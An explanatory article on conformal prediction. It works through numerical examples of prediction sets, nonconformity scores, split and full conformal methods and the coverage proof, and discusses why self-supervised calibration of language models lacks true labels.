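# Conformal prediction, and how it differs from calibrating a language model on its own outputs

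## What is a prediction set, and what does it mean for one to be calibrated?

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for attaching an error rate to a predictive model's output. It returns a set of candidate answers instead of a single one, and the set is built to contain the true answer with a probability the user picks beforehand, such as 90%. The method works with any model, from a linear regression to a large neural network, and doesn't require knowing how the model arrives at its output. In its standard form, it does require examples whose true answers are already known. This requirement is hard to meet for language models because the text they write freely often has no true answer to compare it with.

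A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, and the true class of an input is its label. For example, a classifier that sorts photographs of animals into four classes might give one photograph a probability of 0.70 for fox squirrel, 0.15 for grey squirrel, 0.10 for marmot and 0.05 for beaver. Most software would display the top answer, "fox squirrel", perhaps with "70%" beside it.

The user can't tell from either the top answer or the 70% how often the classifier gets such photographs wrong. The top answer alone carries no error rate, and *Inductive Confidence Machines for Regression* (Papadopoulos, Proedrou and colleagues, 2002) calls such an output a "bare prediction". The 70% comes from softmax, an arithmetic step that turns any list of raw scores into positive numbers adding up to one, even when the network is badly trained, so it doesn't imply an error rate of 30%. *A Gentle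 Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) warns that softmax outputs may be "arbitrarily overfit", meaning the network may have fitted the peculiarities of its training photographs so closely that its high probabilities mean little on new ones. The only way to learn the error rate is to collect photographs with known labels and count how many the classifier gets wrong.

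This count needs held-out data, meaning labelled examples that were not used in training. The training photographs are unsuitable because the classifier was fitted to their labels. Held-out examples used to set a threshold are called a calibration set. Angelopoulos and Bates use about 500 in their opening example, which is a small number compared with the data used to train a modern network.

### Coverage, error level and exchangeability

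A prediction set is a set of candidate answers that a method returns in place of one answer. For the photograph above it might be {fox squirrel, grey squirrel}. Where the answer is a number, such as a house price, the set is usually an interval. Write X for the input, Y for its label and C(X) for the prediction set. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, state the usual aim as

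P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α.

The probability on the left is the coverage. The error level α is the share of misses the user accepts, and 1 − α is the target coverage. With α = 0.1, the sets should contain the label at least 90% of the time. The coverage is averaged over the photographs in the calibration set as well as the new one, so it describes the long run and is not guaranteed for each photograph separately.

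Coverage is easy to achieve if the size of the sets does not matter. A program that always returns all four classes has 100% coverage but is useless. A good method reaches the target coverage with small sets and lets their size vary, so that a clear photograph yields one class and a blurred one yields three. A poor model can still reach the target coverage, but its sets will be large.

Angelopoulos and Bates note that building the set directly from the classifier's probabilities does not achieve the intended coverage in practice. This method adds classes, from the most probable down, until their total probability reaches 90%. Here the first two classes total 0.85 (0.70 + 0.15) and the marmot brings the total to 0.95, so the set holds three classes. Such sets would contain the true label at least 90% of the time if the probabilities were exactly right, but they may not be. Conformal prediction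 instead gives every candidate a nonconformity score, which is larger the worse the candidate fits the input, and takes the cut-off from the scores that the true labels received in the calibration set.

This transfer from old examples to new ones assumes exchangeability. Data are exchangeable if reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one source qualify, and so do draws without replacement from a fixed pool. Exchangeable data need not be independent. In an example from Angelopoulos and colleagues, two variables take the values (0,0) and (1,1) with probability 1/8 each, and (0,1) and (1,0) with probability 3/8 each. They are exchangeable because swapping them leaves the joint distribution the same, but they are not independent, since the second is 1 with probability 3/4 if the first is 0 and only 1/4 if the first is 1. For the photographs, exchangeability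 means that the new picture was equally likely to appear at any position among the calibration pictures. If the calibration pictures come from a zoo in summer and the new ones from a forest at night, the assumption is implausible.

### Two meanings of "calibrated"

Researchers use the word "calibrated" both for probabilities and for sets, and the two properties are different.

Probabilities are calibrated when they match observed frequencies. For a yes-or-no question, Angelopoulos and colleagues define perfect calibration by the equation P(Y = 1 | f(X)) = f(X), where f(X) is the model's stated probability of "yes". If the model is perfectly calibrated, a fifth of the cases to which it gives a 20% probability of "yes" turn out to be "yes". Suppose the animal classifier gives its top answer a probability of 0.70 on each of 200 new photographs. If 140 of those answers are right, the 70% is calibrated.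 If only 110 are right, the accuracy is 55% and the classifier is overconfident by 15 percentage points. The expected calibration error, a common summary measure, averages such gaps over all the probabilities the model states.

A model can be perfectly calibrated and still be uninformative. If 30% of the photographs show fox squirrels, a program that answers "fox squirrel, 30%" to every picture is perfectly calibrated on that question, but its answers don't help the user distinguish one picture from another.

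Prediction sets are calibrated if they contain the true label at the rate the user requested. Suppose the user asks for 90% coverage and the method returns sets for 1,000 new photographs. The sets are calibrated in this sense if about 900 of them contain the right animal, whether or not the 0.70 was accurate. The overconfident classifier that was right on 110 of 200 photographs can pass this test with its probabilities unchanged, because the calibration step moves the cut-off until enough sets contain the true label.

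Calibrated probabilities can yield calibrated sets. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) describes as folklore the result that if a model's whole list of probabilities is perfectly calibrated, adding classes until their probabilities total at least 90% gives correct coverage. It adds that such full calibration is often too strong a condition to hold. Calibrated sets don't imply calibrated probabilities, so a user who learns that the sets have 90% coverage still has no reason to trust a 70% probability from the model. *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* (2025) makes a related distinction between producing a probability distribution for the next observation and producing a device that calibrates coverage, and remarks that people often conflate them. A method can provide both, as *Self-Calibrating Conformal Prediction* (van der Laan and Alaa, 2024) does by combining calibrated point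 predictions with prediction intervals that carry a coverage guarantee.

### Origins

Conformal prediction grew out of work at Royal Holloway, University of London, in the late 1990s. *Learning by Transduction* (Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik, 1998) started from the support vector machine, a classifier whose boundary between two classes depends on a few of the training examples, the support vectors. Its algorithm tried both possible labels for each new example and derived an "incertitude" from the share of support vectors. A prediction with incertitude 0.05 is as likely to fail as a £1 ticket in a fair lottery is to win £20. On handwritten 2s and 7s, the algorithm made five errors in 100 and left one case undecided, while the ordinary support vector machine made one error. *Transduction with Confidence and Credibility* (Saunders, Gammerman and Vovk, 1999) moved to p-values, which come from ranking.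 If a new example is exchangeable with l old ones, the chance that it is the strangest is at most 1/(l + 1). In the same year, *Machine-Learning Applications of Algorithmic Randomness* (Vovk, Gammerman and Saunders, 1999) placed both versions within Kolmogorov's theory of random sequences. These methods had to repeat their computations for every new example. Papadopoulos and colleagues avoided this in 2002 by splitting the labelled data into a "proper training set", which is used to fit the model once, and a calibration set, which is used to measure its errors. They tested this on Boston house prices, with 99 calibration examples in each of 100 splits, and their 90% intervals contained the true price in 93.6% to 97.7% of cases, depending on the variant. According to Angelopoulos and Bates, the statistician Glenn Shafer coined the name "conformal predictor" on 1 December 2003.

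### Language models and the missing label

A language model is also a classifier whose classes are tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Its vocabulary is the fixed list of all the tokens it can produce, commonly tens of thousands or more. The model's basic operation is next-token prediction. In the formal description given in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026), the model uses the text so far to compute one raw score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A rule then picks a token, for instance the most probable one. The model appends it to the text and repeats the process until it produces an end marker or reaches a length limit.

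Whether a label exists depends on where the text comes from. If "On the way home she bought" comes from a published novel, the label is the novel's next token, perhaps "flowers", and anyone can check whether a prediction set contains it. In free generation, where the model is writing something new such as a story, there is no label, because "flowers", "bread" and "a" would all be acceptable and there is no existing text to check against.

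The missing label is a bigger problem than self-supervised training can make it seem, because that training still uses targets from outside the model. The procedure has the model predict the next token at each position in recorded text, then adjusts it to give more probability to the token that actually follows. This requires no human labelling, but somebody wrote "flowers", and the model's probabilities had no influence on that.

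Self-supervised calibration means setting a threshold, or a scale of confidence, from the model's own outputs without labels. Suppose a user asks a model the same factual question ten times and gets "1912" seven times and "1913" three times. The share of answers that agree is the model's self-consistency, here 70% for "1912", and "1912" can serve as a self-label, which is the model's own answer used in place of a true label. *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes a training method of this kind, which uses the frequency of each answer as the target for the model's stated confidence and penalises the squared gap between them. The target for "1912" is 70% even if the correct year is 1913.

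The phrase "self-supervised calibration" has no settled meaning in the literature, and it overlaps with similar terms. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) takes self-consistency as its target but uses the word "unsupervised" in its title. *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Self-Calibration* (2025) uses "Self-Calibration" to mean training a model's confidence on answers it generated itself. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) uses "label-free self-supervision" to mean training on the probability the model gives to the word "True" when a prompt asks whether its answer is correct. All of these concern confidence scores. *Unsupervised Conformal Inference* (2025) is closer to prediction sets. It uses the term "unsupervised conformal calibration" and computes its scores from features of the model's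 answers, such as how far repeated answers agree.

Other papers use the same terms for unrelated tasks. *DST-Calib* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) presents a "self-supervised calibration framework" for aligning a camera with a LiDAR sensor, which measures distances with laser light. In *Channel Selection for Mixture-of-Experts Decoding Needs No Calibration Data* (2026), calibrating on a model's own generations means fitting thresholds that save computation, with no claim that any answer is true. The work of Seedat, Jeffares and colleagues is the most likely to cause confusion because it uses self-supervised tasks within conformal prediction itself, to improve the prediction intervals. Their method still relies on a separate calibration set with labels.

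With a labelled calibration set, the threshold is based on facts that someone established independently of the model, such as what the animal was, what the house sold for, or which word the novelist wrote. Without labels, the same calculation can still produce a threshold from the model's own answers, but it is unclear what facts, if any, support that threshold.

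## How is the set built from a calibration set and a nonconformity score?

Most users of conformal prediction run the 2002 version with a separate calibration set, now called split conformal prediction. Here, n is the number of calibration examples and s(x, y) is the nonconformity score of candidate y on input x. The procedure has five steps.

1. Fit the model on the proper training set and leave it unchanged from then on.
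2. Choose the score function s without looking at the calibration set.
3. For each calibration example, compute the score of its true label, sᵢ = s(Xᵢ, Yᵢ).
4. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up to a whole number. This score is the calibrated threshold, q̂.
5. For a new input x, return every candidate that scores at most q̂, so that C(x) = {y : s(x, y) ≤ q̂}.

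Calibration uses the true labels at step 3. Training usually needs labels too, but computing the threshold doesn't require the training labels, so a user can start from a model that someone else trained. Step 3 scores only the true label of each example, so q̂ reflects how badly right answers can fit the model's output. Step 5 doesn't need the true label because it scores every candidate.

The order of the first three steps matters. The textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues allows any score built from the training data. But if a user tried ten scores on the calibration set and kept the one that gave the smallest prediction sets, the score would be fitted to the calibration examples, and those examples would no longer be comparable with a new one.

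### A worked example

Take the animal classifier again, with 19 calibration photographs and α = 0.1. Let the score be one minus the probability that the classifier gives to a label. Suppose the 19 true labels receive these scores, in order:

0.02, 0.04, 0.05, 0.07, 0.09, 0.12, 0.15, 0.18, 0.22, 0.26, 0.31, 0.35, 0.41, 0.48, 0.56, 0.64, 0.72, 0.83, 0.94.

The position is ⌈20 × 0.9⌉ = 18, and the 18th smallest score is 0.83. A label scores at most 0.83 if its probability is at least 0.17. For a new photograph, the classifier gives 0.55 to fox squirrel, 0.25 to grey squirrel, 0.15 to marmot and 0.05 to beaver. Their scores are 0.45, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95, so the prediction set is {fox squirrel, grey squirrel}.

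The model assigns these two labels a total probability of 0.80. This can be lower than the 90% coverage target because it is the model's estimate for one photograph, whereas coverage is a rate over many photographs.

The threshold is the same for every photograph, but the size of the set varies. An output of 0.90, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01 gives one label, and an output of 0.30, 0.28, 0.22 and 0.20 gives all four. The user can change α without computing any new scores. With α = 0.2, the threshold is the 16th score, 0.64, and the first photograph's set shrinks to fox squirrel alone. With α = 0.05, the threshold is the 19th score, 0.94, and marmot is added to the set.

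The "+ 1" in the formula counts the new photograph as a twentieth member of the ranking, which the proof relies on. It makes little difference in a large calibration set. With 500 examples, the rule takes the 451st score instead of the 450th.

With eight calibration examples and a 90% target, the threshold q̂ should be the score at position ⌈9 × 0.9⌉ = ⌈8.1⌉ = 9 in ascending order, but there is no ninth score. The largest of the eight can't be used instead, because a new example can have a one-in-nine (11%) chance of scoring higher than all of them, and the user accepts only 10% misses. The textbook's convention is to set q̂ to infinity, so the prediction set contains every candidate. The prediction set can therefore exclude candidates only with at least nine calibration examples for a 90% target, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%.

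### Scores for classification

Angelopoulos and colleagues call the choice of score the most important decision in applying the method. The simplest score for a classifier is one minus the probability it assigns to the label. Only the ranking of the scores matters, so other formulas that put the candidates in the same order give the same sets. Examples are minus the probability, which the textbook uses, and minus its logarithm, which *Few-shot Conformal Prediction with Auxiliary Tasks* (2021) suggests.

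*Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels* (Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman, 2016) gives a strong argument for this score. It shows that if the true probabilities were known, then apart from a technical condition about ties, the smallest average set size at a given coverage would come from keeping every label whose probability reaches one fixed cut-off. Adding any label to an input's set makes the set one label larger, but the gain in coverage is proportional to the label's probability. Adding the most probable labels first, across all inputs together, therefore reaches 90% coverage with the smallest average set size.

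The drawback of using a single cut-off for all inputs is that coverage can be lower on hard inputs than on easy ones. Suppose half the photographs are clear, with one label at 0.99, half are blurred, with labels at 0.50, 0.31 and 0.19, and these probabilities are exactly right. A cut-off of 0.31 keeps one label for a clear photograph and two for a blurred one. Coverage is then 99% on the clear photographs and 81% on the blurred ones, which averages to the required 90%.

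To even this out, Romano, Sesia and Candès (2020), in *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage*, proposed the cumulative-probability score, also known as the APS score, for adaptive prediction sets. A label's score is the total probability of all the labels ranked at or above it. If y has rank r and p₍₁₎, p₍₂₎, … are the probabilities from largest to smallest, then

s(x, y) = p₍₁₎ + p₍₂₎ + … + p₍ᵣ₎.

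The score adapts the rule of adding labels until their probabilities reach 90%, but the total needed comes from the calibration set instead of being fixed at 90%. A second version subtracts a random part of the label's own probability, u × p₍ᵣ₎, where u is a random number between 0 and 1. The table gives the scores for the photograph in the worked example.

| Label | Probability | One minus probability | Cumulative | Cumulative, with u = 0.4 |
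|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox squirrel | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| Grey squirrel | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Marmot | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Beaver | 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

Each score needs its own threshold, so the earlier threshold of 0.83 does not apply to the cumulative score. The calibration photograph whose true label had a probability of 0.98 scored 0.02 under one minus probability. Because that label ranked first, the photograph's cumulative score is 0.98, one of the highest in the calibration set. Without the random term, the photographs that the classifier got right with the most confidence raise the threshold. If the 18th smallest cumulative score is 0.98, the new photograph gets three labels instead of two.

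The random term removes this effect. The program draws one u for each photograph and uses it for all of that photograph's candidates, as *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (2025) specifies. The photograph with 0.98 can now score anything from 0 to 0.98. Romano and colleagues point out that if the model's probabilities are right, the scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 for every input, easy or hard, and the threshold settles near 1 − α as the calibration set grows. With q̂ = 0.90 in the example, the marmot enters the set if 0.95 − 0.15u is at most 0.90, which requires u to be at least 1/3. The set therefore includes it two-thirds of the time, and the coverage is 0.80 + 0.15 × 2/3 = 0.90.

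Randomisation can also produce an empty set. In an example from Romano and colleagues, three labels have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the target coverage is 50%. The top label alone would give 60% coverage, so the procedure leaves it out one time in six and returns an empty set. The 2025 paper on open-set classification notes that a user can always put the most likely label back, though this raises coverage above the target. The one-minus-probability score can also give an empty set, when no label's probability is high enough to meet the cut-off.

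Many users would rather accept a little extra coverage than a random answer. *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (2023) remarks that patients wouldn't want to hear that their diagnoses depend on a random seed. Angelopoulos and Bates report that practitioners usually leave the random term out. Their formula for the cumulative-probability set also includes the label at which the running total first reaches q̂, to avoid empty sets. With q̂ = 0.98, this formula would add the beaver to the set above, but their sample code applies the plain rule and stops at the marmot.

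The cumulative-probability score works less well when there are many classes. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction*, tested it on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with a 90% target. With the ResNet-152 network, the sets had the right coverage but contained 10.4 labels on average, while returning a fixed number of top labels needed only 2.63. The sets were large because the tiny probabilities of the many unlikely classes are mostly noise, so the order of these classes is close to random. When the true label is one of them, its cumulative score is very high, which raises the threshold for every photograph.

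The remedy penalizes low-ranked labels by adding λ to the score for each place beyond a chosen rank k. With k = 5, the sixth label scores an extra λ and the seventh an extra 2λ. This reduced the average set to 2.11 labels at the same 90% coverage. The penalty cuts off large sets, including those for photographs that really are hard, so it must not be too heavy.

The pseudocode in both of these 2020 papers mistakenly takes the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th "largest" score instead of the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest. In the worked example, that would make the threshold 0.04 instead of 0.83.

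### Scores for numerical answers

When the answer is a number, the usual first choice of score is the absolute residual, s(x, y) = |y − f(x)|, where f(x) is the model's prediction. The candidates that score at most q̂ are those within q̂ of the prediction, so the set is the interval from f(x) − q̂ to f(x) + q̂. Suppose a model predicts house prices and the 18th smallest of 19 calibration errors is £30,000. A house with a predicted price of £250,000 gets the interval from £220,000 to £280,000.

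Every house gets an interval £60,000 wide, from a small flat to a mansion. This is too wide where prices are easy to predict and too narrow where they are hard to predict. The score can instead be the residual divided by an estimate of the typical error for that kind of house. If the threshold for this scaled score is 1.8, a flat with a typical error of £10,000 gets a margin of £18,000, and a mansion with a typical error of £60,000 gets £108,000. Papadopoulos, Vovk and Gammerman (2014), in *Regression Conformal Prediction with Nearest Neighbours*, devised six such scores for a model that averages the outcomes of the most similar past examples. These generally gave much tighter intervals than the plain residual.

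Scaled intervals still extend equally far above and below the prediction, which doesn't suit lopsided data. *Conformalized Quantile Regression* (Romano, Patterson and Candès, 2019) starts instead from a model that estimates the two limits directly. It uses quantile regression, which fits a curve that a chosen share of outcomes should fall below. To fit the 95% curve, training penalises an outcome above the curve 19 times as heavily as one the same distance below it, which pushes the curve up until only about one outcome in 20 lies above it. The 5% curve reverses these weights, so about 90% of outcomes should fall between the two curves. In practice the share can differ, and the paper reports that it could be well below 90% for neural networks trained this way.

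Their score measures how far an outcome lies outside the fitted interval. Write lo(x) and hi(x) for its two ends. Then

s(x, y) = max{lo(x) − y, y − hi(x)},

which is positive outside the interval and negative inside it. Suppose the model gives a house the range £200,000 to £320,000. A sale at £335,000 scores 15,000. A sale at £240,000 scores −40,000, because the nearer end is £40,000 away. The final prediction set runs from lo(x) − q̂ to hi(x) + q̂. If q̂ is 12,000, the range widens to £188,000–£332,000. If the original intervals were too cautious, q̂ is negative, and a value of −5,000 narrows the range to £205,000–£315,000.

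On simulated data where the noise varied with the input, the plain residual score gave intervals of length 2.91. The average length was 2.86 with a scaled residual and 1.99 with conformalized quantile regression. All three methods covered about 91% of outcomes with a 90% target, so the better score shortened the intervals without lowering coverage.

### Why a useless score still gives valid sets

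*A tutorial on conformal prediction* (2007) states that any real-valued score gives sets with valid coverage, but that the sets will be small only if the score measures well how different an example is from the others. Three bad scores for the animal classifier illustrate this.

The first score function gives every label the same number, say 5. All 19 calibration scores are then 5, so q̂ is 5 and every candidate label enters the set. Papadopoulos et al. discuss this case for numerical answers, where the set becomes the whole number line, and conclude that such regions are "useless, but they will never be misleading".

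A second bad score is random noise, drawn afresh for each candidate label. The true label of a new photograph has an 18 in 20 chance of scoring at or below the threshold, which is the 18th smallest calibration score, so the coverage is 90%. Each wrong label has the same chance, because the score doesn't separate wrong labels from true ones. The set therefore holds 3.6 of the four labels on average, and with 1,000 classes it would hold an average of 900. A good score gives wrong labels higher values than true ones, so the threshold can exclude most of the wrong labels.

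The third is a programming mistake, in which someone uses the probability itself as the score and forgets to subtract it from one. The 19 scores now run from 0.06 to 0.98 and the 18th smallest is 0.96, so the set keeps every label with a probability of at most 0.96. The photograph in the worked example gets all four labels. A photograph with fox squirrel at 0.97 gets the other three labels but not fox squirrel, which is probably correct. Coverage over many photographs is still at least 90%, because the threshold was chosen to limit how often the correct label is left out. Looking at the size of the sets would reveal the mistake, but checking coverage on new labelled photographs would not.

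### Full conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction is fast, but it can't use the same labelled example both to fit the model and to set the threshold. When labels are scarce, this makes the model worse and the sets larger. Full conformal prediction, the original form of the method, uses every labelled example for both purposes.

To keep the scores of the old examples comparable with the score of the new one, it includes the new example in the fit as well. The new label is unknown, so the procedure tries every candidate. For each candidate y it takes these steps:

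1. Add the new input to the labelled data, with y as its provisional label.
2. Refit the model on all n + 1 examples.
3. Score all n + 1 examples with the refitted model.
4. Keep y if its score is at most the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest of the other n scores.

Suppose four journeys to work took 10, 12, 13 and 15 minutes, and the user wants a set for the fifth with 80% coverage. The model predicts the average of all five times, including the candidate for the fifth, and the score is the distance from that average. The cutoff is at position ⌈5 × 0.8⌉ = 4 among the other four scores in ascending order, so a candidate stays in the set unless its score is larger than all four. With a candidate of 14 minutes, the average is 12.8, the candidate scores 1.2 and the 10-minute journey scores 2.8, so 14 stays. With a candidate of 30 minutes, the average is 16, the candidate scores 14 and the next highest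 score is 6, so 30 is excluded. Solving for the points where the candidate's score ties with the largest of the others gives a set from 8⅓ to 16⅔ minutes.

The refitting must not depend on the order of the data, because the new example must be treated the same as the old ones. In split conformal prediction, training may depend on the order.

Most users avoid the full version because it takes too much computation. A classifier with K classes needs K refits for every new input, so the animal classifier would need four for each photograph. To predict one token, a language model would have to be retrained once for every token in a vocabulary of many thousands. Angelopoulos and Bates give a higher figure, (n + 1) × K, although the algorithm they describe refits only once per candidate. Roughly that many fits are needed when each score leaves out the example being scored, because each example then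 needs its own fit. *Exact Optimization of Conformal Predictors via Incremental and Decremental Learning* (2021) analyses this variant. With 1,000 labelled photographs and four classes, the variant needs about 4,000 fits per new photograph.

When the answer is a number, there are infinitely many candidates, so users normally test a fine grid of values. Some models let users compute the set exactly, without a grid. *Predictive inference with the jackknife+* (2019) lists linear regression, ridge regression and the Lasso, which are all forms of straight-line fitting. The nearest-neighbour method of Papadopoulos and colleagues also allows this, because a candidate's standing can change only at a limited number of points, which the program can compute and sort.

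Researchers are still looking for ways to reduce the computation for other models. *Accelerating Conformal Prediction via Approximate Leave-One-Out* (2026) replaces exact refits with approximations. *Optimizing In-Context Learning for Efficient Full Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses a model that takes the labelled examples as part of its input, so trying a new candidate requires a new input instead of retraining.

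Cross-validation offers a compromise. Romano, Sesia and Candès divide the data into parts, fit one model for each part with that part left out, and score each example with the model that did not train on it. Every example is then used for both fitting and calibration, and the model is fitted only once per part. The guaranteed coverage falls from 1 − α to about 1 − 2α, though the coverage in their experiments usually still reached 1 − α. Papadopoulos and his co-authors judge the loss from a simple split negligible for large data sets, so the extra computation of the alternatives is mainly worth considering when labelled examples are few and the model is quick to fit.

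## Why does the coverage guarantee hold for any model?

The guarantee comes from ranking scores, so it holds however good or bad the model is. The 19 calibration photographs and one new photograph each have a score for their true label. If the 20 photographs are exchangeable, the new photograph's score is equally likely to have any of the 20 ranks. It therefore has an 18 in 20 chance of being among the 18 lowest, and whenever it is, the prediction set contains the true label.

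### The proof by ranks

Let sᵢ = s(Xᵢ, Yᵢ) be the score of the i-th calibration example, and let sₙ₊₁ = s(Xₙ₊₁, Yₙ₊₁) be the score of the new example with its true label. We can't compute sₙ₊₁ before the label is known, but the proof only requires that it exist. Let k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ be the position of the threshold. If k is larger than n, the set contains every candidate, so the guarantee holds automatically. Otherwise, the proof takes four lines and follows the textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues.

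1. The prediction set contains the true label exactly when sₙ₊₁ ≤ q̂, the k-th smallest of the n calibration scores.
2. The n + 1 scores s₁, …, sₙ₊₁ are exchangeable.
3. With probability at least k/(n + 1), sₙ₊₁ is no larger than the k-th smallest of all n + 1 scores.
4. Whenever that happens, sₙ₊₁ ≤ q̂, so the coverage is at least k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α.

Line 1 restates how the procedure builds the set. Line 2 holds because the examples are exchangeable and the same fixed function turns each one into a score, so shuffling the examples shuffles the scores in the same way. Line 3 holds because at least k of the n + 1 scores are no larger than the k-th smallest, whatever their values, and sₙ₊₁ is equally likely to be any of the n + 1.

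Line 4 replaces the list that includes the unknown score with the list the user has. If sₙ₊₁ is no larger than the k-th smallest of all the scores, fewer than k calibration scores lie below it, so the k-th smallest calibration score is at least sₙ₊₁. The last inequality holds because k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.

If no two scores tie, exactly k of the n + 1 values are at or below the k-th smallest, and the coverage is exactly k/(n + 1). Rounding up adds less than one to the position, so it adds less than 1/(n + 1) to the coverage. Together the two bounds are

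1 − α ≤ P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

The table gives the results for a 90% target.

| Calibration examples | Position k | Lower bound | Coverage without ties | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 18 | 90% | 18/19 = 94.7% | 95.3% |
| 19 | 18 | 90% | 18/20 = 90% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 901 | 90% | 901/1,001 = 90.01% | 90.10% |

Ties between scores can only raise the coverage. In the extreme case, the score that gives every label the number 5, all the scores tie and the coverage is 100%. Angelopoulos and colleagues account for ties by adding the probability of a tie between the new score and a calibration score to the upper bound. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that a user can always avoid ties by adding a little random noise to the scores.

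The upper bound limits the coverage and not the size of the sets, which can still be large if the model is poor.

### What the "+ 1" does

A simpler rule would take the smallest threshold that covers 90% of the calibration labels. With 20 calibration examples, this is the 18th-lowest score. A new score falls at or below it with probability 18/21, or 85.7%, which is below the 90% target. The simpler rule falls short because it leaves the new example out of the ranking. The conformal rule counts all 21 examples and uses position ⌈21 × 0.9⌉ = 19, which gives 19/21, or 90.5%.

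The correction in effect counts the new example as a miss in advance. With 20 calibration examples, one miss plus the assumed one makes 2 in 21, or 9.5%, which is within the 10% limit. Two misses plus the assumed one make 3 in 21, or 14.3%, which exceeds it. With 1,000 examples, the conformal rule allows 99 calibration misses instead of 100, and leaving out the correction would lower coverage only to 89.9%.

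### What the proof uses

The proof uses exchangeable data, a score fixed before calibration, and true labels in the calibration scores. All three enter through line 2.

The training data can come from a different source than the calibration examples and the new one. According to Angelopoulos and colleagues, it is enough that the calibration and new examples are exchangeable given the training data. A user can therefore take a network trained on studio photographs, calibrate it on labelled photographs from a zoo, and have the guarantee for further photographs from that zoo.

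None of the four lines depends on the model's accuracy, a particular data distribution, or a large n. Many other statistical guarantees hold only approximately, with an error that shrinks as the sample grows, or only if the data follow a particular distribution such as the normal.

The proof also covers full conformal prediction, which refits the model for every candidate label. Only the fit with the true label determines whether the prediction set contains that label. In that fit, the new example is one of n + 1 training examples, and the scores are exchangeable if training does not depend on their order. The fits with wrong labels affect only the size of the set.

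If the calibration photographs have no labels and the user substitutes the classifier's top answer for each, the calibration scores are the scores of top answers. But coverage in line 1 still depends on the score of a true label. The n + 1 scores no longer come from the same calculation, so line 2 fails.

With the one-minus-probability score, the model's top answer never scores higher than the true label. If a classifier gives a photograph of a marmot 0.15 for marmot and 0.55 for fox squirrel, the photograph should contribute a score of 0.85, but it contributes 0.45 when the top answer replaces the true label. This substitution can therefore only lower the threshold or leave it unchanged, and the same is true of the coverage of the true label. Without the true labels, any guarantee about the truth would need some other assumption.

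Line 2 also fails **if the user tunes the score on the calibration set**, even when every label is correct. In an exercise from the textbook, a user has two models that predict a number, such as a house price, and keeps the one with the smaller squared error on the calibration set. This choice favours a model whose errors happened to be small on those houses. The new house had no influence on the choice, so its score tends to rank higher than it should.

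In an extreme case, the tuned score is 0 for each calibration photograph with its true label and 1 for everything else. All the calibration scores are 0, so the threshold is 0. Every candidate label for a new photograph scores 1, so the prediction set is always empty and the coverage is zero.

Ordinary tuning does much less harm. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Parametric Scaling Law of Tuning Bias in Conformal Prediction*, measured the extra coverage error from using the same examples for tuning and calibration. They used CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, with 1,000 calibration examples and a 90% coverage target. The extra error was negligible for most methods, including the penalty on low-ranked labels and temperature scaling, which adjusts all the probabilities with a single number. It was large for vector scaling, which has separate parameters for each class, and for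 a method that fine-tunes the model itself.

On ImageNet, the coverage error from vector scaling grew by more than 50% when the researchers tuned all of its parameters instead of 60%. It fell by about half when they increased the calibration set from 6,000 to 10,000 examples. Their theorem, which assumes independent draws from one source, explains this pattern. For any setting of the parameters and any threshold, there is a gap between the share of calibration scores below the threshold and the true probability that a score falls below it. The theorem bounds the coverage error by the usual rounding term plus the expected value of the largest such gap over all settings and thresholds. The largest gap tends to grow with the number of possible settings and shrink with more data.

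Tuning one or two numbers on a thousand calibration labels therefore does little harm in practice, but the exact guarantee no longer holds. Tuning them on a separate set of labelled examples restores the guarantee.

### A prediction set as a collection of tests

A second proof of the guarantee uses hypothesis testing. A test rejects a null hypothesis if the data would be too surprising if that hypothesis were true. At level α, a valid test rejects a true null hypothesis with probability at most α.

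A permutation test can check whether data are exchangeable. The user picks a statistic and computes it for every possible ordering of the data, including the actual one. The p-value is the share of orderings in which the statistic is at least as large as in the actual one, and the test rejects exchangeability if the p-value is at most α. If the data are exchangeable, all orderings are equally likely, so the actual one has at most a 10% chance of being among the 10% with the largest values, which is when a test with α = 0.1 rejects.

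To build a prediction set this way, fill in a candidate y as the label of the new photograph and place the photograph last. The statistic is the score of whichever example comes last. Twenty photographs have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orderings, but each photograph comes last in the same number of them, so the p-value reduces to a count over 20 scores:

p(y) = (1 + the number of calibration scores that are at least s(Xₙ₊₁, y)) / (n + 1).

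The candidate stays in the set if p(y) is greater than α. The results below use the 19 calibration scores from the worked example.

| Candidate | Score | Calibration scores at least as large | p-value | In the 90% set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox squirrel | 0.45 | 6 | 7/20 = 0.35 | Yes |
| Grey squirrel | 0.75 | 2 | 3/20 = 0.15 | Yes |
| Marmot | 0.85 | 1 | 2/20 = 0.10 | No |
| Beaver | 0.95 | 0 | 1/20 = 0.05 | No |

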